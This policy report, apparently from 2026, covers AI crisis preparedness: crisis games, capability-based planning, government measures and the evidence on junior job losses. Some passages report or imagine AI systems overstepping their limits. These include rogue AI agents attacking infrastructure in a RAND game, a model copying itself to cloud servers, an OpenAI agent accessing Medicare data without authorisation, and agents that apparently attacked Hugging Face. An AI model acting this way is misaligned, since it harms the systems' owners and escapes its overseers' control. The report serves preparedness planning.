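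Most of the technology for this is still at an early stage. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the AI Futures Project's recommended storyline, estimates that equipment to monitor data centres for a US–China agreement would take one to two years to get ready. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow 8- to 64-fold in that time. This is a reason to fund verification long before anyone decides to slow down. Fist and colleagues recommend a fully verifiable data centre and prizes for new methods. They also want intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring another country's computing power without its help, which would be useful if talks failed and during the years before an agreement could take effect.

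## Exercises, emergency plans and standing bodies in government

A trigger achieves little if the officials who receive the alert do not know who is in charge or what the law allows them to do. They can find out beforehand by rehearsing a crisis. The government can then make specific agencies responsible for whatever the rehearsal showed was missing.

### How RAND's crisis games work

RAND ran 26 crisis games between June 2025 and February 2026 on a platform called Infinite Potential. In each game, AGI advances faster than governance, and players must plan immediate and longer-term responses. The five scenarios cover business and civil society, a cyber surprise, energy in Europe, the geopolitics of energy on the Korean peninsula, and a case called Remote Control.

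*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format and reports on four runs of another scenario in the series. Ten to 16 people play for two hours without preparation. In these runs they played the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players, who discuss possible responses and agree on a recommendation to the president.

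The game has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second takes place a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through computer systems worldwide. The players reconsider their earlier advice and decide what to do next. In some sessions they also work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it.

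RAND sets its games 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology and politics have otherwise hardly changed. Players therefore have to work with existing agencies and laws, which makes gaps easy to see. But AI could become far more capable over that period. Defenders would have better AI too, which the games largely leave out.

### What the players lacked

Players needed to know who had attacked before they could choose a response. If it was China, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help in locking down networks within days. A government could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

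Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Players lacked the means to carry out most other responses.

| Missing capability | Purpose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down selected machines | To stop infected vehicles and robots without halting everything | Many companies own them, some of them abroad |
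| Rapid analysis of AI models | To find out who runs an agent and whether the attack was deliberate | Most of the experts work for AI companies |
| Trusted communications | To coordinate with companies and allies when ordinary networks are unsafe | Nobody can set them up once the crisis has begun |
| Backups for finance, food and health care | To restore services that cannot be repaired quickly | They must not share the weaknesses of the main systems |
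| A back channel to China | To cooperate against a threat to both countries | Each side may suspect the other of the attack |

The players also wanted a plan for talking to the public, but they disagreed about what to tell people. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a different threat, but its list of proposed capabilities is partly similar. It includes tracking the spread of dangerous technology, an early-warning system for disease, and better intelligence. In both scenarios, much of what players wanted would help a government find out what was happening. That is a good argument for spending on detection and analysis before more specialised equipment.

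### The Canadian exercise

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held an exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report that about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day on 26 March 2025. They had received a background paper in advance, and they discussed five scenarios for 2030:

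- **AI Stall:** AI stays at about its present level and becomes easier to control, but misuse grows.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is very advanced but short of AGI. Users can mostly control it, but society depends on it in ways that make the whole system vulnerable.
- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more actors have superintelligent AI that they can control, and may go to war.
- **Hyperpower:** A single actor controls superintelligence and could become a tyrant.
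- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody can control the superintelligence.

Precarious Precipice comes closest to fast progress without an explosion. The proposed response is to manage disruption and coordinate regulation, which gives a ministry little specific to act on. Some of the report's wider recommendations are more concrete. Governments could decide which tasks AI should not take over, such as launching nuclear missiles, or limit how quickly a sector automates. They could also make computer systems harder to attack and help people who lose their jobs.

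The main recommendation was to start preparing immediately for AGI or superintelligence to arrive within five years, because it might take as little as one or two. Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence, so the exercise was bound to give it a lot of attention. Officials who attended the workshop could use what they had learned immediately, but other governments had to wait for the public report, which appeared in 2026, at least nine months later.

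### What a game can and cannot prove

RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list what has not occurred to them. A game can reveal such things because other players make unexpected moves and ask awkward questions. One game is enough to show that officials are unprepared if those who hold the relevant jobs cannot say who may order a data centre to disconnect.

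Conclusions about how governments would behave need much more evidence. PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, gives four conditions for drawing general lessons from a wargame. Players must act as they would in real life and resemble the real decision-makers. There must be enough players and runs, and the rules must not predetermine the result.

The Robot Insurgency games only partly met these conditions. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, but 11 of those were in the same session, and another session had only one. Most of the other players were analysts, who may know more about AI than a cabinet secretary but have less experience giving orders to an agency.

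Four runs are also very few. Even if all four groups asked for the same capability, the true share of such groups that would ask for it could be as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level and assuming the groups are independent. Agreement among 26 groups would raise that minimum to 89%, but RAND divided its 26 games among five scenarios, or about five games each. These percentages also don't measure whether the capability would help.

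The game's design also affects its findings, because players who do not know who attacked them will naturally want better attribution. Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with players who can identify the attacker quickly. If those players still failed to contain the agents, attribution would not be the main obstacle. This comparison would be more useful than many more runs of the original game.

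Running more games doesn't remove these limits. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on 43 runs of another AI game, Intelligence Rising, over four years. They found that races between AI developers were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. The pattern is worth taking seriously, but it comes from the facilitators' experience of a game they ran, set in a world its designers imagined. Girven, writing about RAND's games, describes their aim as preparedness rather than prediction, which is a sensible limit on what they can show.

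### From scenarios to capabilities

Games produce long lists of things that governments lack. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a way to choose among them. Armed forces and emergency services already use capability-based planning, which starts from what an organisation must be able to do and not from the event it considers most likely. The method has four steps:

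1. **Build a library of scenarios.** The team chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each, they picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. They looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and preferred the more severe one if several fitted.
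2. **List the capabilities.** Each pairs an action with its target, for example "contain" with "deployed AI systems". The list has 65 pairs.
3. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters first decide whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.
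4. **Apply a decision rule.** The government decides what kind of capability it values, and the ratings show which ones qualify in the most scenarios.

Their example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers shows what the ratings are about. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone could legally compel the cloud provider to shut the model down. If nobody has that power, the government has found a gap that might also matter in other crises.

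The choice of decision rule reflects the government's attitude to risk.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | it helps and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis and its side effects are not severe |
| Do no harm | it helps and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | it helps and the response would fail without it |
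| Worst case | it meets the "no substitute" rule in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

The scenarios carry no explicit probabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of their library implicitly weights them. The danger is clear from an American list of disaster scenarios, where 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism and skewed the resulting capabilities towards that threat. The library's scenarios fit the British Take-Off world much better than Slow Burn, and one of its questions for loss-of-control cases is whether AI has already improved itself recursively. A government that wants to prepare for fast progress without an explosion would need to add more scenarios with that kind of progress.

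### What the pilot found

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with no more than two people rating each, and calls the results illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under nearly every rule, so a government could begin with these even if its ministers disagreed about risk. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, because coordination was useful in almost every scenario but seldom enough to end a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in just 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems came first with 32%.

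All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. This pattern is plausible because governments already have health agencies and cyber teams but few people who have had to contain an AI system.

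In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response depended on 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government has a 90% chance of being able to use each one when needed, and the chances are independent, it will have all 12 only 28% of the time. Raising each chance to 99% increases that to 89%. Making only half the preparations may therefore provide much less than half the benefit. This makes it important to know which capabilities are indispensable, but the pilot is too small to settle that.

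Rating the whole matrix would be a lot of work for a small research team but little for a government. The 28 scenarios mentioned in the text give 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs. Three raters spending ten minutes each on every pair would need 910 hours in total, or about 23 working weeks for one person. Recruiting raters who understand both AI and emergency powers would be harder than paying them.

Mengesha and colleagues make two criticisms of Britain's existing plans. First, the security risk assessment behind the national risk register requires an estimate of likelihood and leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes many of the surprises AI might bring. Second, *AI Scenarios 2030* covers a wide range of futures but concentrates on describing them rather than on what government must be able to do in them. The second criticism is fair to the scenarios themselves but less fair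 to their recommended uses, such as stress tests and backcasting, which are meant to lead to actions.

The proposed method identifies what a government should be able to do but not when to pay for it, so officials would still need triggers for spending. It also doesn't measure what any particular government can already do. Its cheapest advice is to choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance and to check which companies, regulators and allies would take part in the response. Britain already assesses its 23 national response capabilities, but nobody has the job of working out which ones AI will require across departments.

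### Britain's measures of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government would use advanced AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, a central monitoring service had already helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The technology ministry, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute would work out procedures for responding to and containing incidents involving AI agents. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* adds that these procedures would cover support for people affected.

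The minister also said that the government would consider amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the policy lead of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Reporting might apply only to victims, such as hospitals and utilities, and not to the companies whose systems caused the harm.

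That criticism was sound, though the faster repairs were an improvement and required no new law. The minister was also able to announce that the AI Security Institute was testing the latest models again. The Tribune recounts reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. Even with excellent staff, the institute can do little about a model it cannot access, so Britain's plans need to allow for losing access again.

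About six weeks after the speech, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a review of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised a national cyber plan for 9 December.

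The bill would require organisations that provide essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It does not yet cover government services, and ministers promised only to review whether it should. The reporting duty would therefore not have applied to the attack that prompted the announcement. Extending the bill to departments such as Work and Pensions would clearly improve it.

The cabinet committee fills one of the needs identified in the pilot by creating a permanent forum for AI issues at the top of government. It could settle disputes between departments and decide who leads in each kind of crisis. But ministers cannot convene quickly enough to take urgent steps such as disconnecting a server overnight, so officials need the authority to act before the committee meets.

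### Arrangements in America and Europe

The American defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, created an AI Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, more than a year after the act became law. The committee could act on what it learns during that time if it meets regularly, but if it exists mainly to write the report, it would be preparing for systems already out of date. Congress could check how the committee is working by asking for the dates and decisions of its meetings.

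The United States spends much less on civilian AI testing than Britain does. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. The minimum of $84 million that Fist and colleagues recommend would roughly match British funding.

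Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, recommend that the European Commission's president commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", drawing lessons from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. They found that the EU had little ability to follow progress at the frontier and that its companies' models were 6 to 12 months behind it. The new report would address how Europe could benefit from AGI without becoming dependent on others, prepare its institutions for rapid change, and contribute to international stability. RAND, which published the study, wants someone with exceptional political authority to lead the work.

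A respected leader might persuade governments to act together, though they have so far planned separately. But Draghi's report took about a year, and AI could change greatly while its successor was being written. The Commission could request the report and still give existing bodies some immediate tasks, such as agreeing which office a member state should call when an AI agent attacks systems in several countries.

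### Testing the financial system

Banks are a likely route for an AI shock to spread, because they share suppliers and owe one another money. The FCA, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury advising firms to consider automated defences that work as quickly as AI-driven attacks, and to be able to recover quickly from disruption. The Bank of England warned of risks from frontier AI again in November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

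Under guidance, each firm judges its own readiness. In a supervisory stress test, the authority sets the same shock for every bank and checks which would withstand it. An AI stress test could begin with a simulated attack that disables a supplier many banks rely on, and measure how long each bank takes to restore payments.

It could also test what happens if AI disrupts employment quickly. Suppose a bank has lent £100 billion to office workers, and job losses cause an extra 4% of those loans to default. If the bank recovers 60% of the defaulted amount, it loses £1.6 billion. With profits of £500 million a year, it could absorb that loss without touching its capital if the defaults were spread evenly over five years. If they all came in one year, its capital would fall by £1.1 billion. Supervisors should therefore vary the speed of the disruption as well as its final size.

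### Response times in 2026

The Australian Medicare case shows how long it can take for a response to begin. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed information on a government website without authorisation. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

The July attack on Hugging Face came to light much sooner. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

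| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Medicare: access to government notice | 84 |
| Hugging Face: start of attack to public disclosure | 5 |
| Hugging Face: start of attack to OpenAI identifying its agents | 9 |

The intervals measure different things, so they do not show that companies respond 17 times as fast as governments. Hugging Face was the victim and noticed the attack itself, whereas the Australian government depended on someone telling it. The two Medicare dates also do not show how much of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI noticed the incident and how much came afterwards. Better monitoring would shorten the time before discovery, while a duty to notify, such as a 24-hour reporting rule, would shorten only the time after it.

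In 84 days, an agent or an attacker could do a lot with the information. An eight-day repair time is a great improvement for a government, but it is still longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face.

The Robot Insurgency game is realistic about how long attribution takes, since its investigators need roughly a week and OpenAI needed nine days. But its players learn of the attack almost at once because people have died, whereas in the Medicare case 12 weeks passed before the government could have held its first meeting. A useful new exercise would begin with a company's letter about an incident three months old. Officials would have to find out what the agent did, whether it is still active and whom they must inform before deciding how to respond.

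## Planning for job losses before they can be measured

Job losses from AI may continue for years before anyone can establish that they are happening. A firm that stops hiring juniors leaves no record of the people it would have taken on. Recessions, interest rates and remote work also affect many of the same occupations, which makes it hard to tell which losses AI caused. A ministry that waits for clear evidence before it starts building a benefit system or retraining programme will then need several more years to finish it.

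### Waiting for evidence with the machinery ready

Sarma and colleagues argue that support for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible, as long as governments are ready to provide it. Preparations include room in the budget for more generous unemployment insurance, places on retraining courses, and portable benefits, which workers keep when they change employers. Preparing also matters politically, because voters may stop supporting investment in AI if they don't trust the government to manage the disruption.

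The advice assumes that disruption unfolds over years. An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose AI eliminates two million jobs at a steady rate, over either ten years or two. Officials notice the rise in unemployment after 100,000 job losses and need another six months to establish that AI is the cause. An existing system can start paying within three months, while a new one takes three years to build.

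| System | Jobs lost before help starts, over ten years | Jobs lost before help starts, over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Built only after officials establish the cause | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Ready, but waits for officials to establish the cause | 250,000 | 850,000 |
| Ready, and pays whatever the cause | 150,000 | 350,000 |

If displacement is slow, having a support system ready solves most of the problem. If it is fast, a government that starts from nothing begins helping 19 months after the last job is lost. Even the prepared government leaves 850,000 people waiting, 500,000 of them only because it requires proof of the cause. Sarma and colleagues' position therefore holds for fast displacement only if payments don't depend on proof that AI is responsible. The 2026 research shows that such proof is hard to obtain.

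### What the payroll records show

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its records to track between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could automate their tasks, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

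By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% from its starting level in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other three, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so the records contain no sign of widespread job losses.

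Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Departures fell at least as much in the exposed occupations as elsewhere, the opposite of what mass dismissals would produce. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this pattern is hard to explain by interest rates or remote work, and the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

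Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. The data fit two explanations. Something other than AI may have harmed young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the formal, written-down knowledge that graduates bring to their first job, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's effect.

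The sample also differs from the country as a whole because it contains few very small firms and, since it follows the same employers throughout, no new ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 points in a large official household survey, where the margin of error included zero. The national gap may therefore be well below 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early descriptive indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

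### Why unemployment may not rise

A study of recent graduates seems to contradict the payroll evidence. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American college graduates, according to Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*

Both results can be true. Suppose 100 graduates would once have become junior analysts, and 19 of them now work in shops or care homes instead. Employment in the exposed occupation is 19% lower but unemployment has not changed, so an unemployment study would miss the move into worse jobs. A payroll study of occupations would detect the drop in analysts, but not what happened to the people whom firms did not hire. The payroll figures are consistent with this kind of shift, since growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. The two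 studies also cover different groups, because many 22- to 25-year-olds have no degree.

Recent graduates face a weak job market. Fortune (2026) gives their unemployment rate as 5.6% in March 2026, compared with 4.2% for all workers. But Employ America, a research group, points out that graduates' position relative to other workers was already worsening before generative AI spread. As late as September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

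### The case for remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) present the strongest challenge to the payroll study's suggestion that AI is responsible. They argue that researchers may be mistaking the effects of remote work for those of AI, because both are concentrated in the same office jobs. Across occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to generative AI and exposure to remote work is 0.77.

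A firm hires a junior partly as an investment, expecting to benefit later from what the junior learns. Working from home makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning, so hiring them becomes a less attractive investment even if AI cannot do any of their work.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Employers that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors afterwards, which is better evidence than a rating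 of which jobs people could do from home.

The timing partly supports them. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming notes that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and had returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022. They have since fallen about 17 points below it, which the end of the boom cannot explain.

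That reply is good but doesn't settle the question. If firms made a single, lasting cut to junior hiring in 2022, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 would keep falling for about four years as older recruits left the age group and fewer replaced them. The gap could therefore still be widening in 2026. If it is still widening in 2028, the cause must be getting stronger.

The two teams also got different results from similar calculations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the other team's calculation as closely as they could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring after allowing for remote work. Young people also did worse in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The difference may come from the data, because one team identified juniors by age and the other by the seniority of the position.

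Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks sent and received by computer, which AI could then take over. If so, there is no single way to divide the decline between the two causes. Lambert and Schindler also do not rule out strong effects of AI, since they studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

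Research from other countries is similarly mixed. Rost and Stephany describe a German study that found a negative but statistically insignificant link between AI exposure and young people's employment, and attributed the decline mainly to the recession. They also cite an IMF study of 110 economies, which found that job advertisements for exposed occupations had fallen relative to others since ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts.

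AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American occupations. The decline is linked specifically to automation, and the link appears in several versions of the analysis. Nobody has established the size of the effect. The evidence justifies preparing for job losses, but it is too weak to support a benefit that only people displaced by AI could claim.

### Would an automatic benefit trigger go off?

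An automatic trigger, like the one that extends some American unemployment benefits, is attractive when researchers disagree about what is causing job losses, because it works the same way whatever the cause. But it responds to the total number of unemployed people, which may hardly change if the losses are confined to young office workers.

The payroll figures allow a rough test. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022, so young workers in exposed jobs were at most 5.7% of all employees. If their employment had grown as fast as that of their peers, it would be higher by 21% of its 2022 level. The missing jobs are therefore at most about 1.2% of the 2022 workforce.

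Even if every missing worker were unemployed, the national rate would have risen by only about 1.2 percentage points in more than three and a half years, or a third of a point a year. That would not set off a hypothetical trigger that extends benefits when unemployment rises by a full point within a year. To set it off, employment of this group would have to drop by about 18% in a single year, with none of those who lost jobs finding other work. If the losses instead spread to office workers of all ages, and they made up 40% of the workforce, a 2.5% fall in their employment would be enough. A national trigger is therefore a reasonable safeguard against broad, fast displacement but a poor one against a narrow shock.

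An extension would also miss most of the people affected so far. It lengthens payments to those who already receive them, but the decline has come mostly from firms not hiring.

A more sensitive trigger could compare the hiring of people under 26 in exposed occupations with their hiring elsewhere, but it would need protection against false alarms. Employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and had lost that gain by November 2022, so a trigger set to respond to a relative fall of ten points would have gone off before ChatGPT was released. Officials would also have to update the list of exposed occupations, since the main ratings in the payroll study date from GPT-4 and newer systems can do much more. Because the trigger could easily be wrong, it should start only cheap, temporary measures, such as subsidies for first jobs, and require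 no more than a review of larger ones.

### Is ordinary unemployment insurance enough?

One objection to special AI measures is that ordinary unemployment insurance is already enough. A clerk who loses a job needs to pay the rent whether the cause was AI, a recession or a badly run company. A benefit only for people who lost their jobs to AI would treat people in the same position differently, and officials would have to settle thousands of disputes about why a firm dismissed somebody. Even the employer may not know the cause if it introduced AI and lost customers in the same year.

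The objection is right about income support. Paying people regardless of why they lost their jobs is fairer and, as the two-million example shows, much faster. A government worried about AI would do better to improve its general scheme than to set up a separate one. It could increase the number of claims the scheme can process or make payments last longer in a downturn.

Ordinary unemployment insurance leaves two gaps. Where eligibility depends on previous work, a graduate who has never had a job receives nothing. Benefits are also designed to be temporary, on the assumption that similar jobs will reappear. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, comparable jobs might not appear in time, and retraining and ordinary job searches would not be enough.

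The cause matters more when a government tries to prevent the losses. If remote work is the main cause, firms may be able to solve the problem by bringing juniors into the office more often and supervising them better. Lambert and Schindler consider this grounds for optimism, and think more dramatic measures would be needed if AI were the main cause. Public money spent on retraining accountants as programmers would be wasted if the main cause were remote work, and perhaps also if it were AI.

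### Measures for a slow and a fast displacement

The usefulness of each measure depends on the pace.

| Measure | If displacement is slow | If displacement is fast | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised first jobs | Keeps a route into office careers open | Does little if firms no longer need the work | Agreements with employers |
| Retraining | Helps while other sectors are hiring | Too few places, and skills may soon be out of date | Teachers, courses and funding |
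| Longer unemployment benefits | Gives people time to find similar work | Essential, but may end before new jobs appear | Legal authority and reliable payment systems |
| Income support without a work record | Expensive for a limited problem | Reaches people whom insurance misses | Records of who is entitled and how to pay them |

If two million people lost their jobs over ten years, a retraining programme with 150,000 places a year could take three quarters of the people displaced each year, but only 15% if the losses took two years. Buying more places in advance would help, but a government cannot know that early which skills to teach.

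A German experiment suggests that subsidies for first jobs are better spent on traineeships that teach judgement early than on routine posts. In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 firms in manufacturing and the information economy to imagine needing extra capacity. Each manager was given either standardised junior tasks, such as data maintenance, or tasks that required judgement, such as handling complicated customer enquiries. Those given the judgement tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Subsidies for routine posts would therefore support the jobs firms are most ready to automate, whereas the traineeships have a better chance of leading to permanent work.

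The managers described hypothetical decisions, and real ones also depend on wages and the quality of applicants. Still, their expectations give reason to worry about the future supply of skills. They expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a significantly larger reduction for beginners. A firm that stops training juniors saves money immediately and can hope to recruit experienced people from competitors later, but this plan fails if every firm stops training them.

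Governments are large employers and are also tempted to cut junior hiring. The benefits ministry could instead keep a small permanent intake of juniors. This would cost little compared with a national training scheme, and the ministry could do it before economists agree about job losses.

### Better data on hiring

Official statistics are poorly suited to detecting a shock of this kind. The monthly American household survey includes too few people to track groups such as 24-year-old bookkeepers, and the data from the larger annual survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used as a check in August 2026 ended in 2024. By contrast, the payroll records they published were only about two months old. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now updates a public dashboard of employment by age and AI exposure every month, though the dashboard depends on one company's willingness to share its records.

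Governments that collect payroll taxes could publish similar figures for all employers, including new and small firms, if employers reported job titles in a common format. Even ADP's records lacked a title for roughly 30% of the sample. The most useful figures would be hires and departures by age and occupation, because total employment can stay level while employers stop hiring entry-level workers.

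For the same reason, a law that required firms to report layoffs caused by AI would be a weak warning system. It would have missed most of the decline in the payroll study, which came from reduced hiring. It would also rely on employers to identify the cause, and a company might blame AI to look modern or avoid mentioning it to escape criticism. Firms could more reliably report how many people under 26 they hired in a given quarter.

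To separate the possible causes, statisticians need to know which firms actually use AI and which let staff work from home. Lambert and Schindler report that the economists Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Such links are better than ratings of whole occupations, but they still leave the cause uncertain. Firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster than others, and firms that haven't adopted it may stop hiring because they expect to adopt it later. A government could learn more by randomly choosing which of its own offices receive an AI system first, then comparing recruitment in those offices with recruitment in the rest.

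### Paying for support when wages shrink

If AI displaced workers quickly, governments would have to spend more on benefits while collecting less tax on wages. Suppose a company pays 100 people £40,000 each, and the government collects 30% of that, or £1.2 million a year. The company replaces them with an AI system that costs £1 million a year. Its profit rises by £3 million, on which it pays 25% tax, or £750,000. If all 100 people claim benefits of £10,000 a year, the public budget is £1.45 million a year worse off, leaving aside any tax the AI supplier pays.

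The result depends mostly on what happens to the workers. If about two thirds of them find equally well-paid jobs, the government breaks even, and if more do, it gains. In the British Transformation Economy scenario, only half of displaced workers find new jobs. In this example, that would leave the government £350,000 short even if the new jobs paid as well as the old ones. If the extra profit goes abroad untaxed, the government breaks even only when every worker finds an equally well-paid job. Strong competition could have a similar effect on revenue by turning the profit into lower prices, though customers would be better off.

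None of this is visible yet in the American payroll data. Total employment has grown, and base pay has not diverged much between occupations exposed to AI and others. The pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, so they would not show a shift towards those forms of pay.

A tax on AI to fill a future gap would bring back the problem of attribution, because tax officials would have to decide which software had replaced a worker and which had helped one. The same AI system can do both, and a tax on every use would discourage uses that accompany flat or rising employment. A general tax on profits avoids this problem, but it could reduce investment or drive profits abroad.

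New taxes, like the benefits they would fund, take years to pass. So finance ministries could work out now how much revenue they would lose if workers were displaced quickly, and which existing taxes they would raise in response. They could also commit to a tax review if the share of national income that goes to wages shows a measured fall. Like a benefit paid whatever the cause of a job loss, the review would not require proof that AI was responsible.

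## How companies plan investment and adoption

Companies that misjudge how fast AI will improve lose their own money. Frontier developers and cloud companies must commit to chips, power and data centers years before they know how much computing their customers will want. Firms that buy AI services can change their plans sooner, but they must decide when to reorganize their work around tools that may be out of date within months.

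### Ordering computing power before demand is known

Anthropic tried to plan for tenfold annual growth, VentureBeat reports. Its revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter of 2026, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "too hard to handle", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic was short of computing power and turned to a rival, Elon Musk, for more.

An annualised rate shows what would happen if one quarter's growth continued for a year, but Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the last column below extends each rate over 18 months.

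| Basis | Growth in a quarter | Annualised | Over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plan | 78% | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| First quarter of 2026, as Amodei described it | about 200% | 80-fold | about 720-fold |
| Second quarter | 144% | about 36-fold | about 210-fold |
| Third quarter | 47% | about 4.6-fold | about 10-fold |

A planner who extrapolated from the first quarter would have expected about 70 times as much business as one who extrapolated from the third. The original plan looks better over a full year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). But revenue includes only the demand Anthropic could serve, and the company acknowledges that customers wanted more computing than it had.

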